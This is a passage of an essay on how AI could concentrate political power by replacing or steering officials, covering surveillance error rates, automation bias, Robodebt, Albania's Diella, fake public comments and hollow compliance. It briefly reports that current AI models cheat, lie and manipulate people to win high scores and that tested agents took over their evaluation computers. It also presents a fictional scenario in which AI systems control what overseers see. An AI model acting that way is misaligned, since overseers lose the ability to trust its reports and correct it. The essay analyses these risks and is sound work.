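People could lose their economic leverage without feeling worse off. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what gets investment. People could still vote out the oligarchs' candidate, as Hungarians did with Orbán, if they noticed what was happening and whoever ran the election let the result stand. If the result were not allowed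 to stand, they could no longer fall back on a strike or a tax revolt.

### Dependence on engineers and suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that AI can free rulers from depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. They decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them, and during a revolt they could delay its warnings by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned off the empire.

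The Russian government already makes concessions to people whose cooperation it needs. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. It had to offer these benefits to the whole profession because it could not know in advance which few engineers it would need.

Most autocracies also can't build leading AI systems, so they rent them. OpenAI is a partner in the Emirates' flagship data centre and will operate it with Oracle. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also describes the shutdown. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavian guards because they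 belonged to no palace faction. A foreign AI supplier has the same advantage, but the US government can cut off an American one. A ruler with a copy of a model on his own hardware would avoid that risk but would again depend on his own engineers.

Gunitsky thinks the engineers will be necessary for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to do with mathematics. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. If he is right, the engineers may be among the next people a ruler can replace.

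The ruler would then have to trust the machines, which have not proved trustworthy. Christiano says that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising this sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Provincial officials who invent good figures for the capital have much the same fault, so replacing them with such agents might not give the ruler more reliable reports.

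A ruler's insecurity, though, is not a check on the ruler. Praetorians can depose one emperor and sell the throne to another without giving the public any more say. If ten engineers are the only people who can stop a government, everyone else has already lost the ability to contest it by ordinary means, whether or not the ruler feels secure.

### Errors in the machinery of control

Another reply is that AI cannot identify a leader's opponents without making mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which it labels someone a risk. If the threshold is low, the system labels innocent people as risks, which gives them a grievance, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think no improvement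 in AI will remove it.

Their main reason is that real threats are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag people who aren't threats. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten. But it will also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people, so only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat. The police can then either ignore the list or pursue the people on it and make thousands of enemies.

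China's pandemic controls show what can follow. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone to their home, often with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Growing anger at the controls led to demonstrations in several cities that November, and in early December Beijing abruptly dropped most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash".

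The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support such a firm conclusion. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 10,000. The dilemma also depends largely on there being too few human analysts to check thousands of alerts. AI agents that can each read a whole file would relieve that shortage. A second check that was also 99% accurate, and made its mistakes independently of the first, would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100.

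The AI probably would not be independent, because it would rely on the same bad data. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a stronger case on this point. People who know they are being watched use coded language and leave their phones at home. Officials suppress or inflate reports of unrest, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Even a more capable model trained on these records will learn what frightened people chose to show.

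The dilemma is also much milder when a ruler monitors his own officials, as Zero Trust did. There are far fewer of them, and the state knows who they are and has their bank records and diaries. Corruption is common enough that a decent share of the alerts will be correct. Plotting is rare, so a search for plotters would still produce mostly false alarms, but a ruler can move a suspect general to a harmless post without proving anything.

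### People who carry out the orders

Even with perfect surveillance, someone would still have to make the arrests. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran is a recent example. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed thirty thousand.

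China's experience supports the same conclusion. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that recorded incidents of public dissent have kept rising in China despite some of the most advanced surveillance in the world. They add that control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and police stations. They acknowledge that surveillance may also have prevented other protests, which can't be counted.

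A leader who keeps to lawful methods needs armed men less. Software can prepare a tax audit or the refusal of a broadcasting licence and send it by letter. It can also keep people at home, as it did with the depositors in Henan. The leader may need the police only if he loses an election and refuses to leave office.

### How quickly institutions change

Sceptics can also argue that governments move slowly because they have procurement rules, unions, old computers, and staff who know how to delay projects they dislike. Zero Trust had reached only 30 counties and cities when the rollback began. Forethought itself concedes that full automation won't happen overnight. Mistakes like those in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' automated claims system are also a good reason to keep human staff. Even if 400 of 500 officials were replaced, there would still be a good chance that someone would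 talk, so a government halfway through automation still has most of its human checks.

This reply is the most persuasive for the next few years, but the pace of adoption depends partly on the people whom the checks are meant to restrain. The Emirates' rulers chose to set a two-year deadline. Staff cuts can also speed up adoption, as at the US Department of Agriculture. Forethought expects emergencies to speed it up further, since a head of state can use emergency powers to deploy systems with little scrutiny.

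A leader could automate a few key offices and leave the rest of the government as it was. An electoral commission or an inspector's office may have only a few dozen staff whose refusal would matter, and software could take over their work. Carrozza and colleagues observe that China took decades to build its system of control on top of an existing network of people, while other governments can now buy large parts of it ready-made. They conclude that AI helps countries that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies, which would make governments that still hold real elections the ones to watch.

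### One author's estimates

Few people have tried to estimate how likely these outcomes are. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Readers who doubt either assumption can't treat the 23% as a forecast. The second assumption also excludes the possibility that worries Christiano, which is that AI systems might disobey.

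More than half of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

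These figures have wide ranges, and nonplus says they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The post first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's report. It also concerns control of the whole world, which is much harder to get than control of one ministry. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages. In that ranking, the greatest danger comes from people who already hold office and can give lawful orders, who are also best placed to decide which officials a government replaces first.

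## How decisions can leave officials and the public who nominally make them

A government can take decisions away from its officials without dismissing any of them. The officials still sign the decisions, but someone else determines what they read and which options they can choose from.

### Steering a decision that someone else signs

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to close a hospital ward. The file runs to 400 pages, but the minister sees a two-page summary, three options and a letter ready to sign. Whoever prepared these pages can steer the decision without writing anything false. They can leave an inspector's doubts out of the summary, drop a fourth option the minister would have preferred, or set a default so that the ward closes on 1 March unless the minister objects.

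Civil servants had this power long before computers, and *The Chancellor Trap* takes its model from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could make every decision himself. No emperor could read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but according to the dynasty's official history he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried military messages gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first. The order mattered because he might approve a war before learning of a famine.

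AI systems that answer questions from an office's files select the relevant documents and summarize them. The software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, then picks the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model writes its summary from those few. A dissenting legal opinion in unusual wording may score as too distant to include, and the official gets no list of what the software left out.

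An official may not have time to check the system's drafts against their files. Suppose an official has eight hours to sign 120 drafts, or four minutes for each, and checking one against its file takes 40 minutes. Each check then takes as long as the official has for ten drafts. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, the official will have to check 50 on average to find a bad one, which takes about 33 hours. Signing drafts unread is therefore a sensible way to finish the work. It is also safer for the official's career, because an official who wrongly overrules the system takes all the blame, while one who signs a bad draft can blame the system.

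This argument assumes that checking a draft takes nearly as much work as writing it. That is true of a judgement that rests on a whole file, but much less so of a legal citation, which anyone can look up in a minute.

*The Chancellor Trap* also tests its prediction that smoother administration hides failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. A rise of 0.1 on the UN's zero-to-one scale for such services was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. But this estimate is significant only by a loose statistical standard, and the version with a firmer result covers six countries. The paper also acknowledges that countries with better services may simply have fewer failures. Its case depends on its historical evidence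 and reasoning, which are much stronger than the statistics.

The fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile relies on the same mechanism, with far more powerful AI. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its systems begin improving each other very quickly. The US government, afraid that China will catch up, puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex has only three of the nine seats, so the other members can outvote it, but it supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other members see.

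The scenario works only if nearly everyone gets advice from the same source. A president with one trustworthy outside forecast could have called the bluff. The scenario rules this out by assuming that the council's systems all run on Apex's technology, that weaker models can't detect their bias, and that citizens' own AI advisers come from the two merging companies. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving now, extreme concentration of power would not be much of a concern, though moderate concentration still would be.

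*The Chancellor Trap* describes a loss of control that is much smaller than a company taking over the country and requires much less to happen. An overworked office and a good drafting tool are enough for a ministry to lose control of its own decisions.

### What happens when people check a machine's work

Governments usually answer these worries by promising that a person will approve each decision. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. He also argued that the promise makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, and then shifts the blame from the people who chose it to the clerk who approved its output.

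Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it gave an incorrect instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

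Doctors catch some of an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make their sign-off a dependable check. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those given sound advice in every case scored 84.9%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The gap shows that some of the errors got past the people whose job was to catch them. Because both groups had AI, the trial doesn't show that doctors would do better without it.

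Reviewers may also accept more of an AI system's errors when rejecting a suggestion creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so an office that recruits enthusiasts to run its new system may miss more of the system's errors.

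A slanted draft can also change what people think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who had the assistant leaned towards its side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. An official who knows the subject would probably be harder to persuade than somebody with no stake in the question.

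The best contrary evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority had used an algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud and wrongly pursued large numbers of families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments there, one of them with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the scandal. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But officials may defer too much to both, and a ministry usually hears from several experts who disagree, while one AI system can advise every official in it.

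Most of these experiments planted random errors. A person who wanted to steer an office would choose errors that look reasonable, and would have months to find out which ones go unnoticed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows in unusual detail how a government can keep making unlawful decisions while its checks continue to operate. The scheme used simple arithmetic, so it can't show what advanced AI would add.

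The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some from as far back as 2010. It compared the earnings people had reported to it with tax office records. According to the text of the official inquiry, as reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the department started with 866,857 possible overpayments across three financial years.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered much longer periods, often a full year, so the department divided the total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then spend six months on benefits with no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each. The system would treat the student as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income, and would calculate a debt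 the student did not owe.

Averaging works for people with steady earnings all year, which many people on benefits don't have. The inquiry's expert witness, writing for Austaxpolicy, called the practice completely flawed and noted that students fare especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

As *The Chancellor Trap* describes, the department then presumed that its own figures were correct and shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. Many had to look for payslips that were several years old. Shifting the burden made the scheme so cheap to run. Staff had managed about 20,000 reviews a year by hand, and at its peak the automated scheme sent out roughly that many notices a week.

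People did appeal, and they often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the department's use of averaging left the tribunal unsatisfied that a debt was accurate. In another 114, it accepted the method without considering the law that might have ruled it out.

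The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. It accepted the rulings for the people who had won and kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal would have gone to the second tier, where the ruling would have become public. By not appealing, the department kept its method out of the news. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

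Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the government did not renew it. The inquiry found too little evidence to conclude that the government was trying to avoid scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed Carney to speak, and in 2018 he published an article attacking the scheme. The article and another tribunal loss prompted the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August 2018, the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

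In November 2019, the government stopped using averages alone to raise debts under the scheme, and the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It also reports a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020.

Labor won the 2022 election after promising a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Its head, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS. The preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also says that the ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal work did nothing effective to hinder the scheme. The Australian Government accepted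 all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report on them, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out only this year.

*The Chancellor Trap* presents Robodebt as a case of software shielding ministers from the suffering it caused, but the inquiry's evidence suggests that people were more responsible than software. Hundreds of tribunal decisions set out the problem in writing, and lawyers explained it again in 2018. Carney thinks that mid-level officials were worried, but that senior officials and politicians stopped them from pursuing it. The paper argues more convincingly that a department working by hand would have collapsed under the complaints. Automation let the department make far more mistakes than its staff could have made by hand, and its managers then chose to tolerate the complaints.

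A court and an election ended the scheme, so it was not entrenched. But it ran for about two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. If the department had used software that could write a plausible defence tailored to each debt, it might have lost fewer of those 431 cases.

### Diella

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, which he called the world's first AI minister. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's online portal, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. As minister, it was to take charge of public procurement, and Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Bisha has since sued, saying she agreed to lend her likeness only to the chatbot.

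The proposal addressed a real problem, since officials and bidders in a small country often know each other. A system without personal ties might well choose contractors more fairly than people do. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama also said Diella would not make final decisions.

Diella was never legally a minister. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points to a decree of September 2025 that makes Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. This would let a prime minister control the system that awards tenders, influence the results, and say that the computer had chosen. Rigging a tender through people is risky because they can talk, Kayser-Bril notes, but changing the system's code or training data might leave no trace.

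So far there are few AI decisions to rig. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported in February that Diella was still technically a chatbot and that there was no public evidence it made decisions on its own. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has described AI in procurement as a goal for a future autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle some procurement processes. He said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, and acknowledged that this differed from the original plan, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. If bidders can inspect every page, much of Kayser-Bril's objection no longer applies.

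The criminal case concerns the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella. In December 2025 a court put senior agency officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of favouring certain companies in tenders and of belonging to a criminal group. They suspect the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that nobody had yet been indicted, and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

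Police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, on 26 August, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). In mid-November Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, still had to report to the prosecutors, who had seized about €40 million in assets from her and four others. The accusations in the case remain unproven.

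*Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* says that prosecutors suspect two officials of favouring companies through unlawful selection criteria. If the allegations are true, an honest AI system would not have prevented the fraud. It would have applied those criteria impartially and picked the favoured company every time. It also could not have protected a rival bidder from threats. The people who write the criteria and the people who hear the appeals matter at least as much as the person or system that scores the bids.

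### Public comments

Governments also ask the public for its views directly. A US agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. Someone who can produce many comments with little effort can make a view held by a few people appear widely shared.

Public consultations could be flooded with fake comments even without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many using the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had submitted another 7.7 million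 against repeal, using invented names.

Many of the fake comments from 2017 could be detected because they repeated the same few texts, but a language model can word each comment differently. Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board rejected the rules in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, an AI-assisted campaigning platform, and that some of the supposed senders told the regulator they knew nothing about the comments. Industry groups and many residents opposed the rules anyway because of the cost, so nobody can say whether the comments changed the result.

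In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators could tell AI-written emails from human ones. They sent more than 7,000 legislators about 32,000 emails on six issues. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model that is now very old, had written the rest. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. The experiment shows that fake letters can take up a legislator's time and perhaps distort an office's sense of what constituents want, but it did not measure any effect on votes.

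Federal agencies may be harder to sway, because they don't treat comments as votes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. It also cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to that study, agencies mention comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. This limits the damage that fake comments can do, but it also means that people who write real ones may have little influence.

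The volume of public comments is a serious problem even when every comment is genuine. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution that changed a single number, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Caputo argues that AI could help agencies read so many comments, and help courts, Congress and the public examine the reasoning behind the decision, where in the past they could often confirm only that a paper trail existed.

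Research by Tran and colleagues suggests that language models can at least help officials read public comments. They used a model to find the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on AI policy. Tested against human annotations, it found about 90% of the sentences that cited evidence, and about 18% of those it picked out were wrong. That is accurate enough for a first pass over comments that nobody would otherwise read. They also found that businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups in comments of equal length, which counts against the fear that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material.

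AI can also help people who would not otherwise take part. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one chapter argues that public debate favours those who already know its vocabulary. AI could explain official language to everyone else and help them turn their experience into an argument that officials will recognise. Some experimental evidence also supports using AI in group discussion. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft statements of common ground for groups of British participants, who preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

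A tenant who uses a chatbot to help describe the damp in her flat may submit a comment that looks just like a forged one. An agency that screened out AI-written text would reject both, so it would do better to check whether a real person endorses each comment.

An agency's software would also have to select which comments to analyze. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments they collected because they were short, and about four-fifths of those excluded came from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of cited evidence, but if an agency's software applied the same cutoff, it would exclude most members of the public who wrote in before any official saw a summary. The summary would still accurately describe the remaining comments.

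## How rules are met on paper, and what AI review adds

Agencies that answer public comments mainly to build a record for the courts fit a pattern that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt many procedures that hardly affect their work because outsiders judge an organisation by whether it has the structures they expect of a respectable one. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum to get funding, however much its pupils learn. Some of these structures would get in the way if staff took them literally, so organisations keep them separate from the daily work, a practice Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Managers also avoid inspecting the work too closely, because an inspection might reveal the gap between the two.

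An institution can meet a rule only on paper without anyone being dishonest. A hospital's managers may sincerely believe in their new safety committee while the surgeons never hear from it and work as they did before.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that courts can come to accept an organisation's formal policies and offices as compliance. The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as signs that an employer did not discriminate. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little clout, or when the case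 depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly. Judges also cannot easily observe how a hiring algorithm weighs applicants.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) makes a similar argument about auditors. They rarely have the time or expertise to examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. They can confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reporting errors, that staff attended the training and that somebody signed the quarterly report, without learning whether fewer patients are being harmed. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check, and scandals that reveal what auditors missed usually lead to more auditing.

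Formal structures sometimes change what people do. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management, but that making particular people responsible for the result did much more. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a post-communist government agency that adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The agency had to hire people to run the procedure, and these recruits believed in it and eventually got the agency to follow it.

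AI could make this kind of accident rarer. Keeping up a procedure for show used to require a lot of clerical work, and some of the clerks might start to take the procedure seriously. An agency whose software writes the justifications avoids most of that work and doesn't hire the clerks who might come to take it seriously.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is an unusually well-studied attempt to regulate AI through disclosure. It covers software that scores or ranks people applying for jobs or promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have it independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid biased tools, but disclosure is meant to lead applicants to avoid the worst employers and employers to choose fairer software.

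For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. About 95% of the employers had no posted audit report, but the study explains why nobody can know how many of them were breaking the law.

The difficulty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can run identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how they say their recruiters use the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer that has posted no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that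 its software isn't covered, or may be hiding a bad audit. The study calls this "null compliance". Because outsiders can't tell these cases apart, they can count only the employers who comply.

Nearly all the published audits report that the tool selected each group at least four-fifths as often as the group it selected most often, the rule of thumb American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. But employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points to forthcoming work suggesting that many hiring tools fail the four-fifths test, and quotes the researchers' view that lawyers may consider ignoring the city's law less risky than publishing evidence for a lawsuit. The city's fines are at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

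Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who often had no way of knowing that software had screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. A disclosure law most needs to catch employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but the department had particular trouble with those employers, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

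Even so, an official from outside the city government checked the department's work and published the results, and the city agreed to make improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has since become much more forceful under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The added staff should help the department find employers who have posted nothing, but those employers can still argue that the law doesn't cover them.

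The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which found that the city relied on agencies to report the AI tools they used. A city spokesperson replied that that year's report documented a record number of tools. That is probably an improvement, but a higher count can't show how many tools the agencies left out.

### Companies' promises to the White House

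In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

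The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero for security may have had strong protections it didn't disclose. A high score can overstate how good a company's practices are, because a company can earn some of it by describing its work well. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) summarise the results as widespread partial compliance, with marketing often replacing reporting.

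Burnat and Davidson also model why a rational supplier would behave this way. A company selling an AI system has to meet a minimum standard of documentation to win the contract. Documenting more than that costs money and gives regulators more evidence to use against the company, so it does only the minimum. How much it spends on reducing harm depends on how likely anyone is to prove that harm occurred. The customer could monitor the system, but a customer that can't afford to change supplier gains little from finding problems, so it monitors less.

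In the paper's numerical example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing, and society would be best off if the supplier removed the risk completely. When switching suppliers is very expensive, the supplier reduces the risk only to 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The documentation meets the same standard in all three cases, so someone who read only that could not tell which supplier was safest. The numbers are illustrative, but the case with expensive switching resembles the invented benefits agency, which could not change its rules without its supplier's help.

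### Symbolic safeguards in six government systems

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems built for police, military or administrative use:

| System | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading vehicle number plates |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding police suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
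| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifying suspected militants as military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combining surveillance data for the police |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payment by face, also used to find protesters |

They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, using procurement notices, technical audits, leaked material and press investigations. At each stage they looked for features that support practices typical of authoritarian rule, such as monopolising force or weakening oversight. They found no clean division between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the features to differ a great deal.

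One of the practices was "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures that help to justify a system without limiting it because nobody meaningfully enforces them. Sania and colleagues recorded these only in the American and Israeli systems. Police officers who search Flock's data have to log a reason, but investigations found many entries too vague to audit. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether each target Lavender identifies meets the criteria in international law and the military's own directives. Press investigations reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a target and checked only that the person was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10%.

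Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Tech Policy Press) that symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in the two largely democratic countries, while control of information and repression before protests appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems. This makes sense if governments that answer to courts and voters need to show that they have safeguards. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions, so the police have less need to appear to comply.

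The evidence for this contrast is thin, though. Sania and colleagues found less information about safeguards in the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems than in the others, so China and Russia may have hollow safeguards that nobody has documented. Six systems are also too few to establish how common the problem is, especially since the study focused on features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research.

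Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned SlimmeCheck, citing tests that showed it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often and performed worse than the process it was meant to replace. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. The city had piloted it with outside evaluators, so it had evidence to act on before the system was in general use.

Vague entries in a police log at least show an auditor that something is wrong. An AI assistant filling in the log for officers could write a specific and plausible reason for every search.

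### How a later government could learn what passes

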